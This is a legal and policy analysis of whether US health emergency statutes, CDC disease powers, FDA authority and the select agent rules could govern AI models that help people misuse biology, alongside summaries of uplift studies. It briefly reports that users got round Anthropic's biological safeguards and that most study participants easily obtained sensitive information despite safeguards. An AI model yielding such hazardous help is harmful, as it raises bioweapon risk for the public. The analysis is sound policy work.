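# Can Public Health Emergency Law Cover AI-Enabled Biological Misuse?

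## What would the law be asked to do about AI that helps people misuse biology?

Some AI systems can answer detailed questions about pathogens, plan experiments, or design proteins and genomes that do not occur in nature. Biologists use them to develop drugs and vaccines, but they could also help someone who wants to cause an epidemic. Specialists call this help biological uplift, meaning an increase in a person's ability to obtain, design, make or spread a harmful biological agent. In *Examining Biosecurity at the Intersection of AI and Biology*, her testimony to a House of Representatives subcommittee, Pannu (2025) explained the concern that uplift could enable more people to carry out an attack.

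Congress wrote United States law on health emergencies and dangerous pathogens before these AI systems existed, with outbreaks, laboratories and medical products in mind. For decades, lawmakers could also count on a shortage of skilled people to help prevent misuse. According to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington policy institute CSIS, the American biological weapons programme of the Second World War employed about 4,500 people. In the 1990s the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo tried to make such weapons with fewer than two dozen technical members and a budget in the millions of dollars, and failed. If AI can stand in for the missing experts, the government will want some control over the AI and will need a law that provides it.

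### Two kinds of model

Uplift comes from two kinds of AI model. A general-purpose model, such as the one behind a chatbot, learns many tasks, including answering biology questions. A biological design tool learns from biological data to predict or design proteins, genomes or other sequences. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which summarises a meeting of more than 50 experts, general-purpose models may make misuse easier for people who know little biology, while design tools may expand what skilled people can attempt.

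It is hard to say how high that ceiling now is. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026), a review of the field, describes work with Evo and Evo 2, two design tools trained on DNA. Researchers used them to write complete genomes for bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting phages were viable in the laboratory. No published study has yet reported designing a new human pathogen with AI and validating it in the laboratory.

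The two kinds of model also come from different developers. A few large companies train the leading general-purpose models, while research groups around the world build design tools. Chan and colleagues cite a survey that counted 1,107 AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries. The survey assessed 57 of the most advanced tools, and 61.5% of those rated potentially dangerous were fully open source. A statute that covered only the big AI companies would therefore miss most design tools. Legislators also can't assume that only experts will use these tools, because, as Pannu noted, AI agents (programs that carry out a series of steps on their own) are making them more accessible to non-experts.

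### How much help AI gives

The measured effect depends heavily on whether the test is done at a laboratory bench or on a screen. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest bench trial. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience worked alone on tasks that together resemble making a virus from a known genetic sequence. They were randomly assigned to use either the internet alone or the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

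That is close to no effect, but so few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real one. The researchers calculated that it had roughly a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks after the fact, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a hindrance) to 2.62.

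The results differ for work done entirely on a computer. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices biology problems of this kind, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with the internet alone (range 2.63 to 6.87). Experts' scores were available for four of the eight problem sets, and the novices with AI outscored the experts on three of those four. The sample was small and participants knew which group they were in, though an effect of that size is hard to explain by expectation alone.

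The main doubt about AI-enabled weapons is that someone still has to make and test whatever a model proposes. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, says that a model's designs may not be viable and may pose no danger. Many specialists add that laboratory work depends on tacit knowledge, the know-how that comes only from practice.

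Others think the 2025 result is becoming less reassuring. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed transcripts and notebooks from that year's bench trial for one task that begins with planning on a computer. Of the 60 participants with AI who requested materials, only 29 began their last attempt with a workable plan. The others' plans were often unworkable because the model had given them bad advice. Twelve of those 29 (41%) succeeded, a much higher rate than the headline result suggests. The models of 2026 no longer make several of the same mistakes, so Rodriguez and colleagues expect that future trials could find more uplift. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) go further and argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. They draw on the experience of working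 scientists rather than a trial, and the physical obstacle remains. But a government that relied on the 2025 result would be relying on evidence about models that are now well out of date.

The companies that train the models have moved in the same direction. In September 2026 Anthropic judged, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, that its model could meaningfully help a person with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It also judged, "with some uncertainty", that the model could not yet replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. Its next model, in November, also stayed below this higher threshold. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the company's account of an exercise in which teams, some of them expert, wrote reports with the model's help. No report has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, yet in one scenario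 13 of the 16 participants said they could not have done the task in the 16 hours allowed without the model. Anthropic set the thresholds itself and decided whether its own models had crossed them.

### Where an agency's power comes from

A federal agency has only the powers that Congress has given it, which lawyers call statutory authority. Without that authority, an agency may advise, publish and persuade, but it cannot compel a private company to do anything. The president can direct federal officials by executive order, but those officials still need a statute to compel a private party. Courts also apply the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to point to clear words from Congress before it claims a power of vast economic or political significance. The doctrine would be an obstacle for an official who wanted to license AI models under a general phrase in an old health statute.

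Much federal policy and guidance, including what the government calls frameworks, binds only those who accept federal money on that condition or who agree to it. The White House's November 2026 policy on checking orders for made-to-order DNA, for example, requires recipients of federal life sciences funding to buy from certified suppliers. The Congressional Research Service observes that the compliance burden does not necessarily reach AI developers. (A developer here means the company or institution that trains a model and decides on its release.) Other arrangements are voluntary. AI companies can share safety test results with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models, but Pannu told Congress in December 2025 that no federal law required them to.

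In its update of 16 November 2026, the Congressional Research Service found that the United States has "no single, overarching federal law" on biosafety and biosecurity with enforceable penalties, apart from the select agent programme, which controls a list of dangerous pathogens and toxins. The rest of the oversight is a mixture of statutes, federal guidance and self-governance that varies with the experiment and the organism. The Service also found that Congress has enacted no law that gives broad regulatory authority over AI or its use in biology.

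This finding about oversight means that there is no general biosecurity statute that an agency could simply apply to an AI model. Other laws remain in place. Making a biological weapon is a federal crime whatever tools the maker used, and the government has powers over trade and national security, though these exist for other purposes.

### What health emergency law does

"Public health emergency law" sounds like a single power to deal with danger. It is a collection of statutes with three quite different functions.

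Part of public health emergency law takes effect when the Secretary of Health and Human Services declares a public health emergency under section 319 of the Public Health Service Act. The department can then draw on emergency funds, if Congress has supplied any, and relax requirements that would slow the response. Most of these powers free the government and the health system to act, and they are unlikely to support orders against a company outside that system.

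The controls on dangerous materials impose duties on private parties whether or not anyone has declared an emergency, but they cover physical materials. The select agent rules require a laboratory to register before it possesses, uses or transfers a listed pathogen or toxin. Possessing a trained AI model does not trigger this requirement because the model contains neither.

The PREP Act, passed in 2005, largely shields those who make, distribute or administer drugs, vaccines and devices from lawsuits over injuries those products cause, once the Secretary issues a declaration covering the products. Congress wanted companies to produce medicines quickly in a crisis without fear of ruinous liability. The Act was not designed to restrain dangerous products, and an AI developer might even try to claim its protection.

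### Five things a government might want to do about a model

Proposals for new rules suggest which powers are missing. *Deterrence by Resilience*, an August 2026 report from Harvard's Belfer Center, recommends mandatory biosecurity tests before a model's release, monitoring for misuse afterwards, incident reporting, and a federal body with the power to set standards. The law would also need to let the government halt a release and to provide for victims if prevention fails. These tasks need separate treatment because a statute that supports one may be useless for another.

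1. Obtain information. Officials would want to know what a model can do, what the developer's own tests found and who has tried to misuse it. At present they learn much of this when a company chooses to publish. In September 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, Anthropic reported that people had got round its biological safeguards; they were working scientists, and the company did not assert that they meant harm. A legal duty to report would have to settle whether an episode like that counts.

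2. Test the model. Reading a developer's results is no substitute for access to the model itself, before release and with the safeguards off. Tests are slow and hard to interpret, though, and the answer depends on the comparison. The 2025 bench trial compared AI with the internet. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a small trial of whether the company's new model, Beam, gave a novice more help than Kimi K3, a model from another company. The result was not statistically significant, and Reflection used it as one input in judging the risk that Beam's release would add. By that measure a dangerous model can show no uplift at all, provided an equally dangerous one is already on the market. A law that required testing would have to say which comparison counts.

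3. Require safeguards. A developer can train a model to refuse certain requests, check who its users are, or leave hazardous material out of the training data. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one model in two forms, one with strong biology safeguards for everybody and one for organisations that apply for access. Anthropic drew that line itself and could redraw it. Safeguards also vary in quality: in the study by Zhang and colleagues, 89.6% of participants reported little difficulty in getting sensitive information despite them. The makers of Evo 2 left viruses that infect humans out of its training data, and other researchers then restored a modest part of the missing ability by training it further on 110 of them, as Chan and colleagues recount. A rule that merely required "safeguards" would have accepted the original version.

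4. Stop or reverse a release. While a model runs only on its developer's computers, the developer can withdraw it in an afternoon if someone has the authority to order it. An open-weight model is another matter. The weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who holds them can run it. Once the developer has put them on the internet for download, it cannot call the copies back, and neither can a court. For these models, and that includes many design tools, the power has to exist before release and someone has to use it in time.

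5. Respond to harm and compensate for it. After an attack the government must detect the outbreak, treat the sick, find out who was responsible and decide who pays. Existing health law is at its strongest in the first two, because a hospital needs the same money and the same vaccines whether or not the attacker had help from a chatbot. Compensation is much less settled. The attacker will probably be dead, in prison or penniless, which leaves the developer, a public fund or the victims themselves to bear the cost.

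## Do health emergency declarations give power over an AI developer?

A health emergency declaration is very unlikely to let the Secretary of Health and Human Services order a private company to test, change or withdraw an AI model. The closest power in health law is a separate 1944 provision on stopping the spread of disease, which the Supreme Court read narrowly in 2021.

Section 319 of the Public Health Service Act lets the Secretary of Health and Human Services declare a public health emergency. After consulting public health officials as necessary, the Secretary must determine either that a disease or disorder "presents" a public health emergency, or that an emergency, "including significant outbreaks of infectious diseases or bioterrorist attacks, otherwise exists". The Secretary does not need a governor's request or Congress's approval, but must notify Congress in writing within 48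 hours. A declaration lasts 90 days unless the Secretary ends it sooner, and the Secretary can renew it repeatedly on the same facts. The American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, points out that no law or rule defines a public health emergency or sets a threshold of severity.

After making the determination, the Secretary may take "such action as may be appropriate" to respond, but the subsection contains no subpoena power, licensing power or penalty for disobedience. A government lawyer who wanted to use it against an AI developer would start with the quoted words, which look almost limitless on their own. The examples that follow them are much narrower: grants, awards for expenses, contracts, and investigations into the cause, treatment or prevention of a disease. A department does all of these with its own money and staff.

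The department's preparedness office, the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), reads the power narrowly. According to its *Public Health Emergency Declaration Q&As*, the Secretary's action must be consistent with "his other statutory authorities". An official would therefore need another statute to support an order to a developer.

### Can there be an emergency before anyone is ill?

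Suppose a developer is about to release an open-weight model. Tests show that it gives novices substantial help with a known pathogen, but nobody has yet misused the model. Could the Secretary declare an emergency?

The words about a disease or disorder do not fit well, because a model is neither, and a disease that nobody has caught is hard to describe as one that "presents" an emergency. The government would have a stronger argument that an emergency "otherwise exists", because the list after "including" is not exhaustive and one of its examples is a bioterrorist attack.

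Past declarations also show how broadly a health emergency can be defined. The only infectious diseases since 2012 on ASPR's published list of declarations are Zika, COVID-19 and mpox. Most of the other entries concern hurricanes, wildfires and floods, and none since 2012 concerns a bioterrorist attack. The longest-running emergency is the opioid crisis, which Acting Secretary Eric Hargan declared on 26 October 2017. His successors kept renewing it, most recently in June 2026 according to that list. The one-sentence renewal that HHS (2026) issued in March gives the crisis's "continued consequences" as its basis.

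So an emergency need not be contagious, sudden or natural, and products that companies make and sell can be part of its cause. That helps the case for covering AI, but the comparison is limited because nobody had to predict the harm from opioids. Opioid overdoses killed more than 56,000 people in 2024, by ASPR's figures.

According to ASPR's guidance, section 319 does not address a "potential" emergency, but the Secretary may act on conditions that exist before an outbreak or disaster, such as when a hurricane is approaching but has not made landfall. A supporter of early action would argue that the imminent release of a dangerous AI model is a similar condition.

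The comparison with hurricanes is weak. Forecasters can tell officials roughly where and when a hurricane will hit, and hospitals in its path have needs before it arrives. Nobody could name the place, the date or even the disease that a particular model might lead to. The wording of section 319 is also an obstacle. In the subsection on the Public Health Emergency Fund, Congress allowed spending where there is "significant potential for a public health emergency", but it did not use those words in the power to declare an emergency. Courts usually presume that such a difference within one section is deliberate.

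A declaration would be much easier to defend if investigators learned that a group had used the model and was now growing the agent, because the Secretary could then point to an attack in preparation. A declaration based on the model alone might also survive for a while, because it would not burden anyone enough to make them sue. The first order to a developer would prompt a lawsuit, and the judge would ask which statute authorised the order.

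### Money, staff and waivers

ASPR's *A Public Health Emergency Declaration* lists many smaller powers that a valid declaration makes available under other health statutes. The Secretary can hire staff for up to a year without the usual competition, adjust what Medicare pays for certain scarce drugs, and make it easier to prescribe controlled drugs by telemedicine. State and local governments can use federal grant money to buy from federal supply contracts. Some drug-tracing requirements stop applying to products distributed for the emergency.

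One of these powers lets the Secretary extend reporting deadlines under health laws and waive the sanctions for missing them, which is the opposite of what an official seeking information from an AI developer needs.

A more useful power lets the Secretary send out questionnaires faster. The Paperwork Reduction Act normally requires an agency to clear a questionnaire with the White House budget office before sending it to ten or more people. The Secretary can waive that requirement during a health emergency, or when a new threat is significantly likely to become one. The department could then send every leading AI company questions about its biological tests within days. But the waiver covers only voluntary collection of information, so a company could decline to answer.

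The power to support investigations has a similar limit. The department could pay for another bench trial like the one Hong and colleagues ran in 2025. Researchers could download an open-weight model themselves, but for a model that runs only on its developer's computers, they would need the developer to give them access and switch off the safeguards.

Even the funding for a declared emergency is uncertain. The Public Health Emergency Fund was empty when the Congressional Research Service (2008) examined it, and ASPR's description of the fund still includes the condition "when funds are appropriated." A Secretary who declared an emergency over an AI model might have to ask Congress for money to respond.

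The department has relied on the opioid declaration to help collect information and to speed up addiction treatment projects and research, according to the Partnership to End Addiction's *Opioid crisis emergency renewed by HHS*. None of this placed a duty on the companies that make or sell opioids. Their duties come from drug laws that Congress wrote for the purpose, which provide for registration, inspection and penalties. A declaration about AI would have no equivalent body of law behind it.

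### Declarations by the president

The president can declare emergencies under two general statutes, the Stafford Act and the National Emergencies Act, which are separate from section 319 and from governors' emergency powers under state law.

| Law | Who acts, and when | What it unlocks |
|---|---|---|
| Public Health Service Act, section 319 | The Secretary, on finding that a public health emergency exists | Grants, contracts, emergency funds, staffing and waivers of health rules |
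| Stafford Act | The president, normally when a governor or tribal leader asks for help with an event that exceeds local resources | Federal aid to state, local and tribal governments, some non-profit bodies and individuals |
| National Emergencies Act | The president, on his own initiative, with no statutory definition of an emergency | Powers in other statutes, which the president must name |

The Stafford Act, a disaster relief law, applies when an event causes, or threatens to cause, more damage than a state can handle. A model that nobody has misused has caused no damage. After a biological attack, the Act could help pay for the emergency response. In 2008 the Congressional Research Service thought it unclear whether the Act's larger form of aid, for major disasters, was available for infectious disease, even when the cause was bioterrorism. But in 2020 the president approved major disaster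 declarations for COVID-19 in every state. The Act sends help to places that have suffered harm, so the officials who administer it would not contact a developer in another state.

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to regulate emergency powers that earlier presidents had left in effect for decades. To declare an emergency, the president issues a proclamation, sends it to Congress and publishes it in the Federal Register. He must also specify which statutory powers he intends to use. The emergency ends after a year unless he renews it. Congress can end it sooner by joint resolution, but the president can veto the resolution.

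A president could already use this procedure to declare a national emergency over AI-enabled biological weapons, without an outbreak or a governor's request. The declaration by itself would change nothing for a developer, because the Act only activates powers that Congress granted in other statutes. Of those statutes, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which covers foreign trade and finance, is the most likely to affect a technology company.

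In health law, combining emergency declarations usually relieves hospitals of some regulatory requirements. In October 2026 President Trump declared emergencies in Florida and Alabama because of Hurricane Isaias, and a few days later the Secretary of Health and Human Services determined that public health emergencies existed there as well. Together, the two declarations allowed the department to waive certain requirements of Medicare, Medicaid and the children's insurance programme (ASPR, *HHS Declares Public Health Emergencies for Florida, Alabama following Hurricane Isaias*, 2026). Section 1135 of the Social Security Act requires both declarations for such waivers.

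### The power to stop disease spreading

Section 361 of the Public Health Service Act is a more promising source of power, because it lets the government bind private parties without an emergency declaration. In 1944, Congress authorised the Surgeon General to issue the regulations he or she judged necessary to prevent communicable diseases from entering the country or spreading between states. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) now exercises this power. People who break the rules can face criminal penalties.

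The U.S. Code lists what the regulations may provide for: inspection, fumigation, disinfection, sanitation, pest extermination, and the destruction of infected or contaminated animals or articles. The list ends with "other measures, as in his judgment may be necessary". But the government may detain people only for diseases the president has named in an executive order, such as cholera, plague, smallpox, Ebola and pandemic influenza.

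The phrase "other measures" in Section 361 could arguably include an order about software, since its wording isn't limited to physical things. A disease caused by an engineered virus that someone has released is still a communicable disease. Section 361 also permits rules to prevent the "introduction" of disease as well as its spread, and suspending a model that supplies expertise an attacker lacks would act earlier than any quarantine.

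However, a Supreme Court decision on how far those words go undercuts this argument. In March 2020, Congress banned evictions for 120 days from rental properties with certain federal support. When the ban expired, CDC used section 361 to impose its own moratorium, covering all residential property nationwide, and extended it several times. Landlords' associations sued. In *Alabama Association of Realtors v. Department of Health and Human Services* (2021), six justices allowed a lower court's judgment against the moratorium to take effect.

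The majority read the two sentences together. In its view, the list shows that Congress had in mind measures that deal with disease by "identifying, isolating, and destroying the disease itself". Without the moratorium, some tenants would lose their homes, some of those would move to another state, and some of those who moved would be infected. The majority found this connection to the spread of disease too remote.

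The chain from an AI model to an epidemic is longer. Somebody has to use the model, obtain materials, make the agent and release it before infected people can cross state lines. Many attempts would fail, as most of the novices did in the 2025 bench trial. The specific items on the list fit no better. Officials may destroy an "article" only if it is infected or contaminated, and model weights are numbers, which can't be either. The closest thing to a product ban in the history of section 361 is a 1975 rule against selling small turtles, which carried salmonella.

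The majority also suggested that CDC's reading could lead to absurd results, such as letting the agency order manufacturers to supply free computers so that people could work from home, or telecommunications companies to supply free high-speed internet. An order to an AI company to change its software would resemble these examples.

Justice Breyer dissented, joined by Justices Sotomayor and Kagan, and a government lawyer would borrow heavily from his opinion. He thought the second sentence enlarged CDC's authority, and he quoted one of its drafters, who told a congressional committee in 1944 that its purpose was to "expressly authorize" inspections and other necessary steps. Breyer also observed that the statute plainly allows quarantine, which arguably restricts people more than a limit on evictions does. By the same reasoning, blocking a chatbot's answers on virology restricts people far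 less than quarantine. This is a respectable reading of an old and loosely worded statute, but only three justices accepted it.

An order to one AI developer about a single model would be far narrower than the eviction moratorium. The moratorium covered at least 80% of the country, where between 6 and 17 million tenants were at risk of eviction, and it overrode state landlord-tenant law. Those facts mattered to the majority's second reason, which concerned the size of the power CDC was claiming. A narrower order would not address the majority's first reason, that the statute concerns measures directed at disease itself.

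The government would have its strongest case during an outbreak, if investigators had traced the attacker's instructions to a particular model and feared imitators. Even then, the order would aim to prevent another attack and would not slow the disease already spreading. CDC would also have to satisfy its own regulation, *Measures in the event of inadequate local control* in the Code of Federal Regulations, which lets the agency's director act after determining that a state's health authorities are not doing enough to prevent a communicable disease from spreading to other states. The agency could write a new rule for models, but section 361 would have to authorize it.

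Section 362 has the same defect. It lets the government bar people and property from a foreign country where a communicable disease exists, if their entry would increase the danger of introducing the disease. Downloading a model from a foreign server brings in no infection, even if the model could perhaps be called "property".

An order can have effects before a court strikes it down. CDC's eviction moratorium began in September 2020 and, apart from a gap of a few days, lasted until late August 2021, although a federal judge had found it unlawful in May. A developer threatened with a fine or prison might hold back a release while it sued. But another judge could block the order within days, so officials could not count on a delay. The Supreme Court majority in 2021 also wrote that agencies may not act unlawfully "even in pursuit of desirable ends".

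### Clear words from Congress

The majority in the eviction case also relied on the major questions doctrine, reasoning that even if section 361 were ambiguous, Congress had not clearly granted a power of such "economic and political significance". The justices cited the number of tenants affected, the almost $50 billion in federal rental assistance as a measure of the sums at stake, and the absence of any other regulation under section 361 of nearly this scope since 1944.

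The following year, in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Court named the doctrine in a majority opinion and made it the main ground of its decision. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), an analysis of the legal risks to AI regulation, describes the case. The Environmental Protection Agency had authority to set standards for power plants based on the "best system of emission reduction", and it used that authority to push the industry from coal towards gas, wind and solar power. The Court held that such a large change to the energy market required "clear congressional authorization", which the agency lacked.

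Mark and Scher have "no doubt" that the major questions doctrine would apply to a federal scheme for approving AI models before release, and they note that private investment in AI passed $100 billion in 2024. They are surely right about such a scheme. The doctrine less clearly applies to a temporary order against one dangerous model, since no court has set a threshold for when a question becomes major. But the government would have to explain why a power it had never used on software in more than eighty years would be limited to one model.

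The government might reply that emergencies are different, because Congress uses broad language in emergency statutes so that officials can deal with the unforeseen. Chief Justice Roberts rejected a version of this argument in *Learning Resources v. Trump*, the Supreme Court's February 2026 decision against tariffs that the president had imposed under emergency powers. He wrote that the major questions doctrine applies to emergency statutes too, according to Reason's *The Supreme Court Just Struck Down Trump's 'Emergency' Tariffs* (2026).

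That statement matters less than it seems to, because only three of the six justices who ruled against the tariffs relied on the doctrine, as King, Farah and Clark (2026) reported in *Supreme Court wields doctrine that killed Obama climate rule against Trump tariffs*. Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026), a law firm's analysis, notes that all six agreed that the text itself did not permit tariffs. A Secretary who stretched section 361 to cover software could also lose on the text, before a judge considered the doctrine.

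Until recently, an agency in this position could also rely on the 1984 *Chevron* doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute even if they would have read it differently. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges must now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may still find an agency's view persuasive, which Mark and Scher say depends on how thoroughly the agency considered the question, how valid its reasoning is, and how consistent it has been over time. An agency treating software as a source of infection for the first time would do badly on consistency.

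Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still expressly delegate a decision to an official. Section 319 does so with the words "If the Secretary determines," and section 361 with "in his judgment." A court would probably give the Secretary some latitude in deciding whether an outbreak is serious enough to be an emergency. But judges decide the outer limits of the power themselves, including whether section 361 covers AI models at all.

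Specialists looking for usable powers have mostly looked outside public health emergency law. *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memorandum from the Institute for Law & AI, surveys the statutes that might support a federal system for tracking and licensing advanced models. Its short answer to whether existing law could support the whole system is "no". The survey is deliberately overinclusive and covers even copyright law and the Communications Act of 1934, but it does not list sections 319 or 361.

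### Medical devices and intended use

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has the kind of powers that health emergency law does not provide. It can require a company to submit a medical device for review before selling it, order its recall, or ban it. It already applies these powers to software, including AI that reads medical scans. If an AI model counted as a device, the government could already do most of what it might want to do about it.

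The Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended for use in diagnosing, treating or preventing disease, or "intended to affect the structure or any function of the body". FDA determines what the company responsible for the product intends from the company's claims, the product's design and the circumstances of its sale. Two programs with almost identical code can therefore have different legal status if one company sells its program to hospitals for detecting tumours and the other sells its program as a general assistant.

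A general-purpose model falls outside the definition as long as its developer offers it for general use, even if people ask it about their symptoms. A developer that advertised its model as a way to diagnose illness could bring it under FDA's authority. FDA would then review whether the model was safe and effective for patients, but that review is not designed to assess whether the model could help someone make a pathogen.

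Biological design tools are even further from FDA's authority. A researcher who uses one to design a protein for a new medicine will eventually need FDA's permission to test the medicine in people and then to sell it. But FDA reviews the medicine, not the software, which is a laboratory instrument whose developer has made no promise to any patient.

A tool that can design a pathogen is not "intended" to affect the body just because the pathogen does. The attacker intends that effect, not the developer. A lawyer might argue that the definition's words about affecting the body still cover the tool, but so literal a reading would also cover a rifle.

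FDA made a similar claim in the 1990s, when it asserted authority over cigarettes on the ground that nicotine was a drug and the cigarette a device for delivering it. In *FDA v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corp.* (2000), the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given the agency power over tobacco, even if the statutory definitions might seem to cover it. The Court's later language about "economic and political significance" comes from that case. Congress gave FDA authority over tobacco by statute in 2009. Tobacco was killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year throughout this period, so the scale of a danger does not by itself give an agency powers that Congress has not granted.

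### Permission to use unapproved medicines

Emergency use authorisation is FDA's best-known emergency power, and it too concerns medical products. It lets FDA permit the use of an unapproved drug, vaccine or device, or an unapproved use of an approved one. FDA must reasonably believe that the product may be effective and that its known and potential benefits outweigh the risks, and there must be no adequate approved alternative.

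A section 319 declaration does not start this process. The Secretary must issue a different declaration, that circumstances justify emergency authorisations, and ASPR lists four possible grounds for it. The Secretary of Homeland Security can find a domestic emergency, or a significant potential for one, involving a heightened risk of attack with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear agent. The same official can instead identify a material threat from such an agent, serious enough to affect national security or the health and security of Americans living abroad. The Secretary of Defense can find an actual or potential military emergency. Or the Secretary of Health and Human Services can find an actual or potential public health emergency that meets similar conditions. (A PREP Act declaration is separate from all of these.)

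Here Congress did provide for future dangers. If a newly released model let many more people obtain a particular pathogen, the Secretary of Homeland Security could cite the model as evidence of a heightened risk of attack. FDA could then authorise an unapproved vaccine or test for that pathogen before the first case. This could be a valuable use of health law against AI-enabled misuse, particularly for an open-weight model that nobody can recall. The process would not involve the developer, which could continue to distribute the model.

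FDA can attach conditions to an authorisation, but they apply to those who make, distribute or use the authorised product. They would apply to an AI developer only if it sought authorisation for its own product, such as software to diagnose the disease. Authorisations also depend on the declaration behind them. On 30 June 2026, the department announced that the COVID-19 declarations for emergency authorisations will end on 26 December 2026 for medical devices and on 29 June 2027 for drugs and biological products (Big Molecule Watch, 2026).

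## Do the select agent rules reach an AI model?

The select agent rules apply to listed organisms and toxins and to some of their genetic material, but not to information about them. An AI model is therefore not a select agent, and a developer needs no registration to train, hold or release one, however much the model has learned about dangerous pathogens. The rules do contain much of what an official would want in a law on AI: a licence that a laboratory needs before it starts work, background checks, unannounced inspections and fines. None of these requires an emergency.

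### How the programme works

In autumn 2001, letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States and made 17 others ill. Congress responded with the Public Health Security and Bioterrorism Preparedness and Response Act of 2002. The health department already had a list of agents and some rules under a 1996 anti-terrorism statute, and the Act kept them in force until the department replaced them.

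One part of the Act, now section 262a of title 42 of the U.S. Code (*Enhanced control of dangerous biological agents and toxins*), directs the Secretary of Health and Human Services to list each agent or toxin with "the potential to pose a severe threat to public health and safety". Another part, the Agricultural Bioterrorism Protection Act, gives the Department of Agriculture the same task for threats to animals and plants. CDC and the Agriculture Department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) run the two schemes together as the Federal Select Agent Program.

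Before listing an agent, the Secretary must consult scientific experts and consider how exposure affects people, how contagious the agent is, and what drugs or vaccines exist. According to the Federal Register, the criteria also include how easily someone could produce the agent or alter its genes. The Secretary must review the list at least every two years and can change it only by regulation.

The health department's rules are in part 73 of title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations. In August 2026 the eCFR's *Select Agents and Toxins*, the government's online text of that part, listed 36 threats to human health, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium and ricin. It also listed eight "overlap" agents that threaten both animals and people, such as the anthrax bacterium and Nipah virus. The Agriculture Department's separate list of animal and plant pathogens had 21 entries at the end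 of 2024, just before a rule published in the Federal Register (2024) shortened it. The most dangerous agents are grouped as Tier 1, a category President Obama ordered the departments to create in 2010. Laboratories that hold Tier 1 agents have extra security duties.

A laboratory that wants to work with a listed agent applies to CDC or APHIS. It names the agents, the rooms, the planned work and everyone who will have access. The FBI checks those people against criminal, immigration and security records, and it normally checks a private organisation and its owners too. After an inspection, CDC or APHIS can issue a certificate of registration, which lasts up to three years and covers specific agents and activities at one location.

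The laboratory must then follow written security, biosafety and emergency plans, keep an inventory, and immediately report any theft, loss or release. Inspectors may arrive without notice. The laboratory needs approval from CDC or APHIS before sending a listed agent to another laboratory, and the recipient must normally be registered for that agent.

The Federal Select Agent Program reported 230 registered organisations and 8,902 people with approved access at the end of 2024. That year it carried out 196 inspections and approved 231 transfers. The FBI's checks identified 18 people whom the law bars from access.

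Section 262a sets civil fines of up to $250,000 for an individual and $500,000 for an organisation, and a separate statute provides criminal penalties. The department can also suspend or revoke a laboratory's registration, and the laboratory must then stop using the agent at once and secure it. The equivalent for an AI model would be the power to stop a release. In a public health emergency, however, the Secretary may exempt a person needed for the response from the programme's rules for 30 days, and may extend the exemption once.

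### Molecules and information

The select agent rules cover certain nucleic acids (DNA or RNA) in their own right, as well as whole organisms. They cover nucleic acids that can produce infectious forms of a listed virus. They also cover synthetic or recombinant nucleic acids that encode the toxic form of a listed toxin, if a cell or a laboratory system can produce the toxin from them. Genetically modified listed agents are covered too.

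A computer file containing a virus's genome does not count as a nucleic acid of this kind, because the regulation defines both synthetic and recombinant nucleic acids as "molecules". The Federal Select Agent Program's *Guidance on the Regulation of Select Agent and Toxin Nucleic Acids* (2017) confirms this by listing "select agent nucleic acid sequence information" among its examples of materials outside the rules.

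| Item | Do the rules cover it? |
|---|---|
| A listed virus in a freezer | Yes |
| Synthetic genetic material that can produce the listed virus by itself | Yes, as if it were the virus |
| Genetic material from the virus that cannot start an infection by itself | Generally no |
| A file containing the virus's genome sequence | No |
| A written protocol for growing the virus | No |
| The weights of a model trained on such files and protocols | No |

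The select agent rules can hardly cover model weights if they don't cover a sequence file. The file records a genome exactly, while a model might reproduce only part of it or suggest something similar.

The programme does regulate some information. A registered laboratory must limit who can open files about its select agents, and its staff must report the loss of any computer holding information that someone could use to gain access to the agents. These duties apply only to laboratories that must register because of the physical agents they work with. If such a laboratory connected an AI system to its restricted files, it would have to control the system's access, but the system's developer would have no duty under the rules. A supporter of wider powers could still cite the laboratory's duties as evidence that protecting pathogens includes protecting knowledge.

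The provision on restricted experiments, section 73.13, also depends on physical work. Without the Secretary's approval, nobody may do any of the following or possess the results:

- give a listed agent resistance to a drug, if it is not known to acquire that resistance naturally and the change could make disease harder to control;
- make DNA containing the genes for certain highly lethal listed toxins;
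- combine the viruses that cause SARS and COVID-19 in specified ways.

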